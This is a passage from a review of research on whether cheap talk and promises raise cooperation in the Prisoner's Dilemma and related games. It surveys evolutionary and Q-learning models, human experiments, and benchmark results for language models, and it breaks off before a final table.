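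Abolhasani and colleagues also found that a handshake works in the Prisoner's Dilemma only if the agents that send a signal also tend to cooperate with others that send it. In a simplified version of their mathematics, the signals agents send are statistically independent of how they respond to signals, and cooperation dies out. Inheritance links the two for a while, because offspring inherit both the signal and the response to it, and a rare signal is likely to come from a close relative.

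Living near relatives does the same. Song, Shen and Han (2025), in *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation*, compared a population in which anyone can meet anyone with a grid on which agents play only their four neighbours. Their model has one signal, which already means "I intend to cooperate", and four strategies:

- signal and always cooperate;
- signal and cooperate only with others who signal;
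- stay silent and defect;
- signal and defect.

When any agent could meet any other, cooperation survived only if payoffs had little influence on whom agents imitated. On the grid, cooperators could survive in clusters, but the result depended on a "reasoning cost" that Song and colleagues applied to the second and fourth strategies. In one set of runs, the payoffs were 1 for mutual cooperation, 1.2 for a lone defector, -0.2 for a lone cooperator and 0 for mutual defection. With no reasoning cost, agents that signalled and defected took over. With a cost between about 0.16 and 0.26, they died out, and both kinds of cooperator survived alongside silent defectors. Above roughly 0.27, silent defectors took over.

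These results depend heavily on the reasoning cost. An agent that always signals and always defects needs no reasoning, yet it incurs the cost, while a silent defector does not. The model therefore in effect penalizes lying, which pure cheap talk doesn't do.

Another way to escape the cycle is to stop relying on the signal. In *Observations on Cooperation* (2020), agents can see some of a partner's past actions and can also use a handshake, which slightly reduces their payoff. Agents that go by past actions can form a stable cooperative population. Defectors do worse in it, and so do mutants that rely on a handshake, because they lose more by checking for the signal than they gain from it. The record of behaviour protects cooperation, since mimics can't fake it just by sending the right message.

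### Why a learned channel goes quiet

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, sees how many points each brings and shifts towards those that have scored well. Researchers can add a communication channel by letting the agent choose a symbol before it chooses an action, without telling it what the symbols mean.

Suppose that early in training a listener happens to cooperate after hearing A and defect after hearing B. The sender then earns:

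| What the sender does | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Sends A and cooperates | 3 | 5 |
| Sends A and defects | 5 | 3 |
| Sends B and cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| Sends B and defects | 1 | 1 |

In the Stag Hunt, the sender learns to send A and cooperate. The listener earns 5 by cooperating after A and only 3 by defecting, so it has no reason to change, and A now works as a promise to cooperate.

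In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the sender learns to send A and defect. The listener then earns 0 whenever it cooperates after A. Eventually it tries defecting, earns 1 and learns to defect. Both symbols now bring the sender the same payoff, so its feedback no longer favors either one. The two learners have reached a babbling equilibrium without reasoning about it. A new accident could start the process again, but it would end the same way.

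This resembles the arrival of the mimics in the evolutionary models. There, a handshake lasted for a while because an agent that cooperated after receiving A had often inherited the habit of sending A as well. But agents that learn independently lack this link, so the sender's policy can change while the listener's stays the same.

This happens even when the players' interests partly align, as long as the listener always does better by defecting. In a repeated game, the listener could learn to punish broken promises, but that requires some memory of past rounds, and learners with such memory may be able to cooperate without any messages.

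Researchers can avoid the problem of invented meanings by giving a learning algorithm ready-made sentences. Crandall and colleagues did this when they studied play with people in a 2018 paper, which Anwar and Georgalos cite.

### Channels that only look used

Agents may exchange many symbols without cooperating. In the simulations by Miller and colleagues, conversations became longer and more varied when cooperation emerged. When it collapsed, the number of different conversations often stayed high for some generations, and their length fell only slowly. During that time, a researcher would count many messages even though the agents were defecting.

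A correlation between messages and actions can also mislead. Suppose a listener ignores all messages and plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying its partner's last action. The sender writes A if it cooperated in the last round and B if it defected. From the second round on, the message perfectly predicts the listener's action because both depend on what the sender did in the previous round, but deleting the channel would change nothing.

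A better test is to keep the history the same, replace the message and see whether the listener acts differently. Lorè and colleagues' follow-up experiment applies this idea to language models by having the researchers write the message and vary the partner's record separately. The test also has to include a case with no message, because Miller and colleagues found agents that cooperated after receiving any token and defected if they received none. Swapping one token for another might not change such an agent's choice, which would make the channel look useless even though removing the token would make the agent defect.

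Even a listener that reacts to messages may gain nothing from them. It could have learned by chance to defect after message B, even though B does not predict what the sender will do. So a researcher also needs to check whether messages carry information about the sender's action, and whether the pair earns more with the channel than without it.

### Q-learning without messages

The comparison with no channel matters because learning algorithms can cooperate without one. The usual test case is Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The agent keeps a table of how much it expects to earn from each action in each situation. If it remembers one round, there are four situations: both cooperated, both defected, only it cooperated, or only its partner did. After each round it updates one entry:

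new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (points just earned + δ × best value in the next situation)

The learning rate, α, sets how quickly new experience replaces old. The discount factor, δ, weights future points as a continuation probability would. The agent usually takes the action with the higher value but sometimes tries one at random.

*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of Q-learners with pairs of people in the same repeated games. In every game T was 50, P was 25 and S was 12, while R was 32, 40 or 48 and δ was 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95. By the formula for grim in the last section, cooperation needs a δ of at least 0.72 when R is 32, 0.4 when R is 40 and 0.08 when R is 48. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium in eleven of the twelve games.

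People cooperated more than the algorithms in all twelve, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. When both R and δ were low, the algorithms never cooperated, but people occasionally did. The result depends partly on how the researchers set up the algorithms. When the Q-learners tried random actions more often, they cooperated more than people if R and δ were both very high, but still less at low and intermediate values.

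Schaefer (2022), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that Q-learners and people learn to cooperate under similar conditions. This is compatible with the gap that Kasberger and colleagues report, because the same payoffs can encourage both groups to cooperate even if one cooperates less.

The two groups also cooperated in different ways. Both used tit-for-tat, but people also used grim, which the algorithms hardly ever used when the same pair stayed together throughout training. Many algorithms instead played win-stay-lose-shift, which cooperates if both players did the same thing in the last round and defects otherwise. If one of two such players defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then cooperate again, whereas the same mistake between two grim players ends cooperation for good.

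Some algorithms cooperated only after both players had defected. When two of these algorithms play each other, they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so their cooperation rate is 50% and their switching rate is 1. With R at 40, they average 32.5 points a round, compared with 40 for steady cooperation. This strategy disappeared and grim became common when Kasberger and colleagues rematched the algorithms within larger groups between supergames.

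*Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) shows how the same alternation can be a step toward steady cooperation. A Q-learner playing against itself goes through a phase of defecting after mutual cooperation and cooperating after mutual defection. Both sides follow the same policy, so they defect at the same time and neither earns the temptation payoff. The estimated value of defecting after mutual cooperation therefore falls until it is lower than that of cooperating, and the learner arrives at win-stay-lose-shift. The proof requires certain starting values and settings, and the learner fails to reach that strategy in simulations that violate them.

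Q-learners can cooperate even with no memory of past rounds. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), two Q-learners repeatedly decide whether to contribute to a joint pot, and keeping the money is the dominant choice. Both learn to keep it when contributions are multiplied by a small factor, but they move in and out of cooperation when the factor is larger. They can't be retaliating, because they have no record of each other's choices.

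## Experiments with people

Unlike the simulated agents of the last section, people know from the start what "I'll cooperate" means, and many of them mind breaking their word. Experiments have shown since the late 1950s that people cooperate more in social dilemmas when they can talk, and these experiments are the benchmark for AI agents. It is less clear why talking helps, and some of the possible reasons may not apply to machines.

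### Ten minutes of talk

*Behavior, communication, and assumptions about other people's behavior in a commons dilemma* (Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee, 1977) reports a much-cited experiment in which each member of an eight-person group chose once, in private, whether to cooperate or defect for real money. *On Getting People to Cooperate When Facing a Social Dilemma* (Dawes, Shaklee and Talarowski, 1976) describes the payoffs. A cooperator started with $2.50 and a defector with $12. Each defection cost everyone in the group $1.50, including the defector, but nobody could end below zero.

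| Others who defect | Cooperating earns | Defecting earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.50 | $10.50 |
| 1 | $1.00 | $9.00 |
| 2 | $0 | $7.50 |
| 4 | $0 | $4.50 |
| 7 | $0 | $0 |

Defecting pays more unless all seven others defect, in which case the choice makes no difference. Each player earns $2.50 if everyone cooperates and nothing if everyone defects.

The groups differed in what they did before choosing. Dawes (1980), in *Social Dilemmas*, gives cooperation rates that correspond to these rates of defection:

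| Before choosing, the group | Defected |
|---|---|
| had no chance to talk | 70% |
| talked for ten minutes about incomes in Eugene, Oregon | 68% |
| discussed the dilemma | 28% |
| discussed the dilemma, then went round the table announcing choices | 29% |

Other accounts of the experiment give slightly different figures, but in all of them discussing the dilemma had a large effect, while unrelated conversation had little effect.

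The announcements at the end did not increase cooperation. Every participant promised to cooperate, so the 29% who defected broke their word. Dawes remarks that a promise was the only reasonable thing to say, whatever one intended to do. Since everyone made the same promise, nobody could tell from it whom to trust. The announcements were also compulsory, and voluntary promises may bind people more.

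Dawes, Shaklee and Talarowski then tested whether participants would cooperate more without talking to each other. An experimenter read out a long sermon about group welfare, exploitation and the fate of whales, and the participants chose in silence. In Oregon, 37.2% defected after the sermon and 75.8% without it. In a similar experiment with students in California, the rates were 32.5% and 46.4%. The people who heard the sermon had made no promises and learned nothing about their partners, so part of the effect of discussion may come from thinking of the choice as a moral one. They may also have been doing what they thought the experimenter wanted. Dawes later conceded that the sermon mixed logic with social pressure and emotional appeal. The wording of a prompt could influence a language model in the same way, even without messages from other agents.

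### How large the effect is

*The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) reports that face-to-face talk raises cooperation by 40 percentage points on average, citing two literature reviews. One of them, *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Sally, 1995), analysed 35 years of published Prisoner's Dilemma experiments and found that pure self-interest usually fails to explain the results. For example, it predicts the wrong direction for the effect of monetary stakes and leaves out the content of the instructions, which altered people's choices.

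*Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010), a later meta-analysis, combined 45 effect sizes and found an average of d = 1.01. Groups with and without talk thus differed in cooperation by about one standard deviation, a large effect by the usual conventions in psychology. The average was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion but only 0.46 for written messages.

A common formula converts d into a change in the odds of cooperating. If 30% of people cooperate without talk, as in the 1977 experiment, an effect of 1.01 would raise the rate to about 73%, close to what Dawes reported for discussion. Face-to-face talk would raise it to about 79% and written messages to about 50%. These figures are rough, but AI agents that exchange text should be compared with people who write to each other, because people cooperate much less when they write than when they talk face to face.

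In *Institutions and Cooperation*, Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2025) examined nine features of Prisoner's Dilemma and public goods experiments from six decades of research. Communication and sanctions (rewards or punishments for what players do) raised cooperation most. Communication had this effect even though cheap talk, unlike sanctions, doesn't change the payoffs.

The effect of group size is less clear. Dawes reported in 1980 that everyone who had compared groups of different sizes found less cooperation in the larger ones, though few of the comparisons were well controlled. Jin and colleagues found only inconsistent support for such an effect. Balliet found that talk raises cooperation more in larger groups. This is compatible with what Dawes reported, because a large group might cooperate little without discussion and gain a lot from it.

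### Promises and learning whom to trust

One explanation is that talk turns strangers into a group whose welfare they care about. The 1977 results count against a simple version of this, because ten minutes of getting acquainted hardly changed behaviour. He and colleagues list several later experiments in which irrelevant conversation also had little effect. If group identity matters, it probably has to come from facing the common problem together. Pavitt (2018), in *The Path to Cooperative Action during Group Social Dilemmas*, treats group identity, norms of reciprocity and fairness, and trust as mechanisms that interact with talk, which would make it hard to attribute the whole effect to any one of them.

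Another explanation is that people make promises and feel bound by them. Anwar and Georgalos cite Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland (1994) for the view that discussion works largely because it leads people to promise to cooperate and then keep their word. A promise could also help without binding anyone, if the listener learns something about the speaker from it.

He and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between two people, with payoffs of T = 12, R = 8, P = 4 and S = 0. They ran four versions:

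- **Baseline.** The players chose first and met afterwards, in silence, for ten seconds.
- **Silent.** They met in silence for ten seconds and then chose.
- **Restricted.** They talked face to face for two minutes but could say nothing that would turn out to be a lie under either choice, which ruled out promises.
- **Unrestricted.** They talked for two minutes about anything they liked.

After leaving out pairs who broke the rules or were friends, the researchers had 276 participants.

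| Version | Cooperation rate | Pairs in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 21% | 4% |
| Silent | 24% | 8% |
| Restricted | 43% | 22% |
| Unrestricted | 77% | 68% |

Seeing the partner first made no significant difference to cooperation. Talking without promises raised the cooperation rate by 19 percentage points, and allowing promises raised it by another 34. Some participants seem to have felt a strong need for a promise. Thirteen pairs in the Restricted version admitted making one despite the ban. In the Silent version, three pairs swapped identity cards, which was no longer cheap talk because each person now held something the other wanted back.

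When promises were allowed, 61 of 74 people made one, and 54 of those (89%) kept it. Of the 13 who made no promise, three cooperated. Promises therefore predicted cooperation well, though they did not necessarily cause it.

He and colleagues attribute 26% of the total effect to people feeling bound by what they said and 74% to "type recognition", or judging whether the partner is likely to cooperate. They reached this split in three steps.

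1. All participants estimated how likely their partner was to cooperate. In the three versions without promises, those who expected more cooperation also cooperated more, and the relationship was nearly the same in each version.
2. The researchers used that relationship to predict what people in the Unrestricted version would have done with the same expectations but no promises. The prediction was a cooperation rate of 62.4%.
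3. The actual rate was 14.6 percentage points higher. They put this difference down to feeling bound, and the rest of the 56-point gap between Baseline and Unrestricted down to changed expectations.

The split means that promises did more by reassuring the listener than by binding the speaker. Promises account for more than a quarter of the effect, since permission to make them accounts for 34 of the 56 points. The abstract of the 2017 published version, also titled *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, likewise describes commitment as an important factor but not the largest.

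The method assumes that expectations cause choices. But participants who met before choosing gave their final estimate of whether their partner would cooperate only after they had chosen, and they were not paid for accuracy. A defector could therefore have claimed to expect defection to justify his own choice, as He and colleagues concede. They point out, however, that the estimates tracked what partners actually did, which mere excuses would not have done. On a scale of 0 to 100, people in the Unrestricted version rated partners who cooperated 36.5 points higher than partners who defected. The difference was 16 points in the Restricted version and close to zero when nobody spoke.

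A player who breaks a promise in this game gains €4 whatever her partner does. If she has a fixed dislike of lying, her expectations about her partner should therefore not affect whether she keeps her promise (see the section on theory). But people in the Unrestricted version cooperated more when they expected cooperation. Many of them probably wanted to cooperate only with someone who would also cooperate.

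Dawes's results seem to clash with this, because discussion worked as well without the round of announcements in his 1977 experiment. The rules may explain the difference. Dawes's groups couldn't ask for public commitments, but they had ten minutes to talk about the dilemma and often raised moral issues. The experiment by He et al. banned any statement that could become a lie, so players in the Restricted version couldn't say what they were inclined to do. The 43% in that version may therefore understate what people can achieve by discussing a dilemma without a formal promise.

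### Guilt or honesty

People may keep a promise because they dislike saying one thing and doing another (lying aversion), or because they dislike disappointing a partner who counted on them (guilt aversion). He and colleagues cite Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), among other economists, for such motives. If the partner never believed the promise, someone who feels guilty only about disappointing a partner can defect with a clear conscience, but someone who dislikes lying still can't.

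He et al. describe an experiment by Ismayilov and Potters (2014) that used a trust game, in which one player decides whether to rely on another, who can then repay the trust or keep the money. The experimenters sometimes did not deliver a written promise and told the sender so. Senders tended to keep their promises even when they knew that their partner hadn't received them. Guilt about disappointing the partner doesn't explain this, because an undelivered promise can't raise the partner's hopes.

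A dislike of lying doesn't clearly explain it either, because players in a control group who exchanged only irrelevant messages were about as trustworthy. Ismayilov and Potters concluded that trustworthy people are more likely to make promises, and that making a promise does little to make them trustworthy.

This is compatible with the 34 points that permission to promise added in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a trust game, the player who repays has already seen whether her partner trusted her. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, neither player knows what the other will do, so a promise can persuade the listener to cooperate even if it changes nothing about the speaker. This effect on listeners could also explain why selfish people changed so much. He and colleagues used a separate test to classify participants as selfish or social. The selfish participants cooperated much less than the others in the Baseline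 version, but the gap was much smaller or absent in the other versions.

### Free messages and prepared ones

Giving players a short list of prepared messages makes the results easy to count but seems to weaken the effect of communication. Charness and Dufwenberg (2010), cited by He and colleagues, found a much smaller effect when they restricted the messages more tightly.

They also cite an experiment by Cason and Mui (2015), in which a leader could exploit a victim unless two other players challenged him together. Some pairs could write freely, while others could send only their intended choice. A stated intention contains everything the two need to coordinate, but free messages proved critical for resistance. He and colleagues suggest that free text lets people explain their motives.

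A prepared promise also tells the reader less about the sender. Anyone can tick the box, and ticking it takes no thought, whereas a message in the sender's own words may show whether she has understood the dilemma and why she wants to cooperate. The strength of the wording seems to matter less. In the Unrestricted version, 11 of 12 people who made a weak promise kept it, as did 43 of 49 who made a strong one. ("Weak" here means that the four people who coded the recordings were evenly split on whether it was a promise.)

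Letting players write their own messages may not be enough to raise cooperation if they can't see each other. In a public goods game with four players, Brosig and colleagues (2003) found that communication raised cooperation only if the players could see each other while they talked. This fits the gap Balliet found between face-to-face and written messages, but it doesn't settle the cause, since people who can see each other also pick up tone and expression and may worry more about what the others will think of them.

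### Repeated games with mistakes

In repeated games, players can also use talk to agree on a strategy and to restore cooperation after something goes wrong. Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) studied this in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, using a Prisoner's Dilemma with errors. Participants played seven supergames with payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0 and a continuation probability of 0.8. Some couldn't communicate, some could talk only before the first round, and others could talk before every round. Dvorak and Fehrler also varied how well players could observe each other. According to Anwar and Georgalos, who borrowed the design, signals about a partner's action were correct only 90% of the time, even under what Dvorak and Fehrler call perfect monitoring.

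Errors like these are a serious problem for a strategy such as grim, which defects permanently after seeing one defection. Suppose two players always cooperate and see only the signals of each other's moves. In each round, the chance that at least one of them sees a false defection is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. The average supergame lasts five rounds, and the chance that neither player sees a false defection in the first four is only about 43%. Two grim players would therefore usually stop cooperating because of a false signal.

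Talk before the first round raised cooperation by 53 percentage points under perfect monitoring. Anwar and Georgalos report that talk before every round raised it further, mainly because players could return to incomplete agreements. The most useful messages were explicit proposals that both should cooperate. With talk in every round, an estimated 94% to 100% of participants used lenient and forgiving strategies, depending on how well they could observe each other. Such players don't retaliate at the first sign of defection, and they return to cooperation afterwards.

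It is less certain how much the later conversations add. Dvorak and Fehrler say that talk before the first round is enough for a high and stable cooperation rate under perfect monitoring. Balliet also found no significant difference between talk before a repeated game and talk during it. But his average covers many kinds of game, and players who never misread each other have less to discuss later on.

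Talk can also reduce cooperation when players make mistakes. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, Arechar, Dreber and Fudenberg (2017) found that talk raised cooperation in noisy repeated games when the returns to mutual cooperation were high, but lowered cooperation when they were small. They conclude that cheap talk helps only if players already have a selfish reason to cooperate. The players in Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment had such a reason, since their continuation probability was well above the threshold for the grim strategy in a game without errors.

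This conclusion can't apply to every kind of game, because talk greatly helped people cooperate in the one-shot experiments, even though they had no selfish reason to do so. One possible reason for the difference is that players in a noisy repeated game repeatedly see what look like broken promises and lose trust, which can't happen in a single round. A defector in a noisy game can also blame an error, just as a cooperator whose move was misread would.

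### Split or Steal

The sums in these experiments are small, so people might keep their word only because honesty costs them little. Far more money is at stake in "Split or Steal", the final of the British television show *Golden Balls*. Two contestants talk in front of an audience and then secretly choose whether to split or steal a jackpot. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that contestant takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything.

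He and colleagues cite studies of this show (Van den Assem and colleagues, 2012) and another game show (Belot and colleagues, 2010) among the evidence that promises can be a very reliable guide to behaviour. Promises can evidently be informative even when the stakes are large. As in the laboratory, though, the people who promise to split may be those who were going to split anyway.

Neither study found a correlation between the two contestants' choices, although the contestants could talk freely. In the Unrestricted version of the laboratory game, partners' choices had a correlation of 0.47. The television payoffs may explain part of this difference. A contestant who expects her opponent to steal gets nothing whatever she does, so splitting costs her no money and lets her opponent have the jackpot instead of wasting it. Belot and colleagues argue that people who care about others, or who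 hate to see money wasted, may cooperate more when they expect the partner to defect. That would offset the behavior of people who cooperate only with cooperators. This pattern is less likely in a strict Prisoner's Dilemma, where being the only cooperator costs money.

### What may not carry over to machines

People in a laboratory experiment still have to face each other afterwards. Dawes recalls participants who asked to leave by the back door to avoid those who had double-crossed them. In one pilot session with public choices, three defectors stayed behind until the cooperators had presumably gone home. He also cites Bonacich's experiments, in which groups of five could talk and cooperated 93% and 94% of the time. The players joked about pushing a defector down the stairs or taking him to small claims court. Bonacich had no silent groups for comparison, so these rates don't measure the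 effect of talk, but they suggest what the players thought was at stake.

Even in the Baseline version of He and colleagues' experiment, players were not anonymous, because they knew they would meet their partner after choosing. The researchers designed it this way to separate the effect of seeing a partner from that of worrying about reputation. Bohnet and Frey (1999) had found that people cooperated more when they could identify each other, but their anonymous players never met, so He and colleagues suspect that concern for reputation produced the difference. An AI agent whose memory ends with the game has no reputation to protect outside it.

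It is also uncertain whether a machine can feel guilt, and Anwar and Georgalos cite evidence that people feel less guilt when they exploit a machine. Real money may matter too, and language models nearly always play for imaginary points. In a 1976 experiment that Dawes reviews, Caldwell told participants to treat each point as if it were worth a dollar, and talk alone did not raise cooperation significantly. Caldwell suspected that they had treated it as a competitive game and might have behaved differently for real money. But Jerdee and Rosen (1974) found that talk had an effect in a hypothetical business game, so imaginary payoffs don't always remove it.

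Agreeing on a plan seems more likely to carry over to AI agents. In a repeated game, an agent can follow a proposal to cooperate without feeling guilt, as long as it understands the proposal and expects its partner to follow it too. Judging the partner is harder for an agent because it usually has only text. People had two minutes of voice and expression, and their estimates still separated cooperators from defectors by only 20 points in mixed-gender pairs, compared with 55 in same-gender pairs. If the same model writes every agent's messages, the promises may be as uniform as those in Dawes's compulsory round, and a reader would learn just as little from them.

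## How language models play without messages

Dawes could tell that discussion raised cooperation because he also ran groups that didn't talk. Studies of language models need the same comparison, but their no-message baseline is less stable. Models differ widely in how often they cooperate without messages, and some prompt changes that don't alter the game can shift a model's cooperation rate by tens of percentage points.

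### The first experiments

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023; journal version 2025), Akata and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 play against a program that defected once and then always cooperated. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that defection, much like a player using the grim strategy. It also defected in every round when the prompt described in advance what the program would do. Akata and colleagues called this unforgiving but conceded that defection can be the best choice against a partner known to cooperate unconditionally.

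Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, found that other early models (Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5) cooperated more than people do in the repeated game. Guo (2023), in *GPT in Game Theory Experiments*, told GPT players to be either fair or selfish and had them play five rounds. Two fair players cooperated nearly 100% of the time, but the rate was below 20% when a fair player met a selfish one.

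### Models of 2025 and 2026

Affonso (2026) made the widest comparison so far in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, testing 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, ten of which he classed as cooperation games. The prompt described the payoffs in words and included the full history and the number of rounds, usually ten. He labelled the actions with neutral letters, such as J and F, and randomised both the letters and their order.

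Cooperation rates ran from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso reports that people cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, roughly the middle of that range. The table gives results for five models, in per cent:

| Model | All rounds | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
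| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 | 88.7 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 | 77.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 | 72.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Most of these models reciprocate, but they differ in round 10, when nobody can punish a defector any more. Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in that round, as a player who cares only about points should, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of its games. Affonso thinks Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, though he grants that it may simply not apply backward induction here. A study of how talk affects cooperation in the last round would therefore need a separate baseline for each model.

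Cooperation also changed between model generations, but not always in the same direction. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. A baseline measured on one version therefore can't be used for the next.

I would be more careful with the overall ranking than Affonso is. The rates pool four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma with public goods games, a commons game and others. The models also faced different opponents. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played each other, themselves and fixed strategies, while the nine frontier models played only fixed strategies, once per combination. The opponent strongly affects how often a reciprocator cooperates. A tit-for-tat player, for example, cooperates in all ten rounds against a partner who always cooperates, but in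 only one against a partner who always defects. The gap of 30 percentage points between Anthropic's cheap and frontier models may therefore be partly due to their different opponents. The trends among the small OpenAI models and the Flash models are more reliable because those models all faced the same kinds of opponent.

### One round, and five ways to change it

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, started from a single round and then added arrangements that might make cooperation pay. They used four games:

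- a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0;
- a public goods game with three players, in which contributions grow by half before the players share them;
- a Traveler's Dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5, and the cheaper one gets the lower price plus 2 while the other gets it minus 2;
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

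The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Each model played against every model, including itself. The prompt told them to maximise their own points and left out the names of the games and actions.

In the single round, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o, from 2024, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it withheld its contribution in about 80% of cases. How often a model cooperates also depends on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which appears in both studies, almost always defected in the single round but opened every one of Affonso's repeated games by cooperating.

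Tewolde and colleagues then tested four families of mechanism, one of them in two versions.

**Repetition.** The same two players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and see the last three rounds.

**Reputation.** Players meet a new, randomly chosen partner each round. In the basic version, they see what the partner did recently. In the extended version, they also see how the partner's earlier partners had behaved, how those players' own earlier partners had behaved, and so on.

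**Mediation.** Players may let a mediator choose their moves according to a public plan. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a good plan is for the mediator to cooperate on behalf of both players if both delegate, and to defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. If Ben delegates, Ann earns 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by refusing.

Contracts let players agree on payments that depend on what they do. If a defector must pay a cooperator 2, for example, cooperation becomes the dominant choice, as it did with the deposit described earlier.

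In the mediation and contract conditions, each agent proposed a design, the agents voted, and they then played under the winning design. In the table, a score of 0 is the payoff when everyone defects, and a score of 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. For this Prisoner's Dilemma, the score also equals the cooperation rate, because each act of cooperation lowers the cooperating agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2.

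| Mechanism | All four games | Prisoner's Dilemma | All four games, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, basic | 0.32 | 0.41 | – |
| Reputation, extended | 0.23 | 0.36 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The last column shows the results of a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn the most. Without a mechanism, this switching removes what little cooperation there was. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it removes the models that cooperate poorly, and nearly all models end up cooperating.

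Repetition encourages cooperation much less when partners change. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation fell from 77% with a fixed partner to 41% with new ones, although the agents could see each partner's record. Showing them more of the history reduced cooperation slightly. Across the games, agents defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner who had defected in the previous round. They even cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record yet. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that a few defectors may reduce cooperation throughout the group when partners rotate. The agents also often mentioned uncertainty about the other player in their reasoning.

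*CoopEval* did not test a message stage, so it does not show whether talk would have changed how these models played. It lists cheap talk among the arrangements that cannot resolve a social dilemma, since defection remains dominant after any message. The proposals for mediators and contracts are a kind of communication, but the winning design takes effect if the players accept it, so it is a commitment. Baseline cooperation was near zero, which left plenty of room for talk to raise it. In a Stag Hunt, where reassurance ought to help most, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o often failed to settle on the better outcome without messages.

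Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* also mentions a follow-up preprint. According to the preprint's title, signals of similarity can induce cooperation. If so, a message showing that the sender is the same model as the recipient could raise cooperation even if it contains no promise.

### The size of the numbers

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change a game for players who care only about those payoffs. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models behave accordingly. Each of five models played ten-round games against itself without exchanging messages, and the models knew the number of rounds. The prompt included the prisoners' story and listed the payoffs as penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10, which the researchers multiplied by one of ten factors from 0.01 to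 1,000. They wrote the prompt in five languages and told each agent either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish."

The second and third columns below give each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten scales. The last two columns show how many percentage points higher the cooperation rate was with the word "cooperative" than with "selfish".

| Model | Lowest | Highest | Effect when no penalty exceeds 1 | Effect at larger scales |
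|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |

Every model's cooperation rate changed by more than chance would explain, and Grok went from mostly defecting to almost always cooperating. The models often changed in opposite directions, so the average over all five varied by only 15 points and wasn't representative of any of them. The biggest changes came at the small scales. Han and colleagues can't tell whether the models react to the size of a number or to how it is written, for instance as a decimal.

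With small penalties, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. Qwen and Grok also did so with larger penalties. Han and colleagues offer no explanation. Because the game is presented as an interrogation, the models may have taken a "cooperative" prisoner to be one who helps the police, but that wouldn't explain why the effect reverses for Claude and Gemini as the penalties grow. Every agent was given one of the two personalities, so the study has no neutral baseline, and Claude's fairly steady average combines two large effects that partly cancel out.

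The prompt language that produced the most cooperation differed from model to model, and within each model the effect of payoff size was about twice as large in some languages as in others. These differences may not be due to language alone, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but asked the agent to maximise a reward, and that contradiction could change behaviour by itself.

There is less evidence on how the story around the game affects play. Affonso planned versions with different cover stories and goals but did not run them at scale. Han and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' choices depended to different degrees on the game itself and on its framing, but their own experiment used only the prison story.

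### Recognising the textbook game

The Prisoner's Dilemma appears in many books and web pages, so a model may repeat the usual advice instead of responding to the payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues suspect this is one reason their models did best in that game.

*Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a direct test with two models from 2024. The researchers flipped payoffs in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and counted how often each model defected in the first round:

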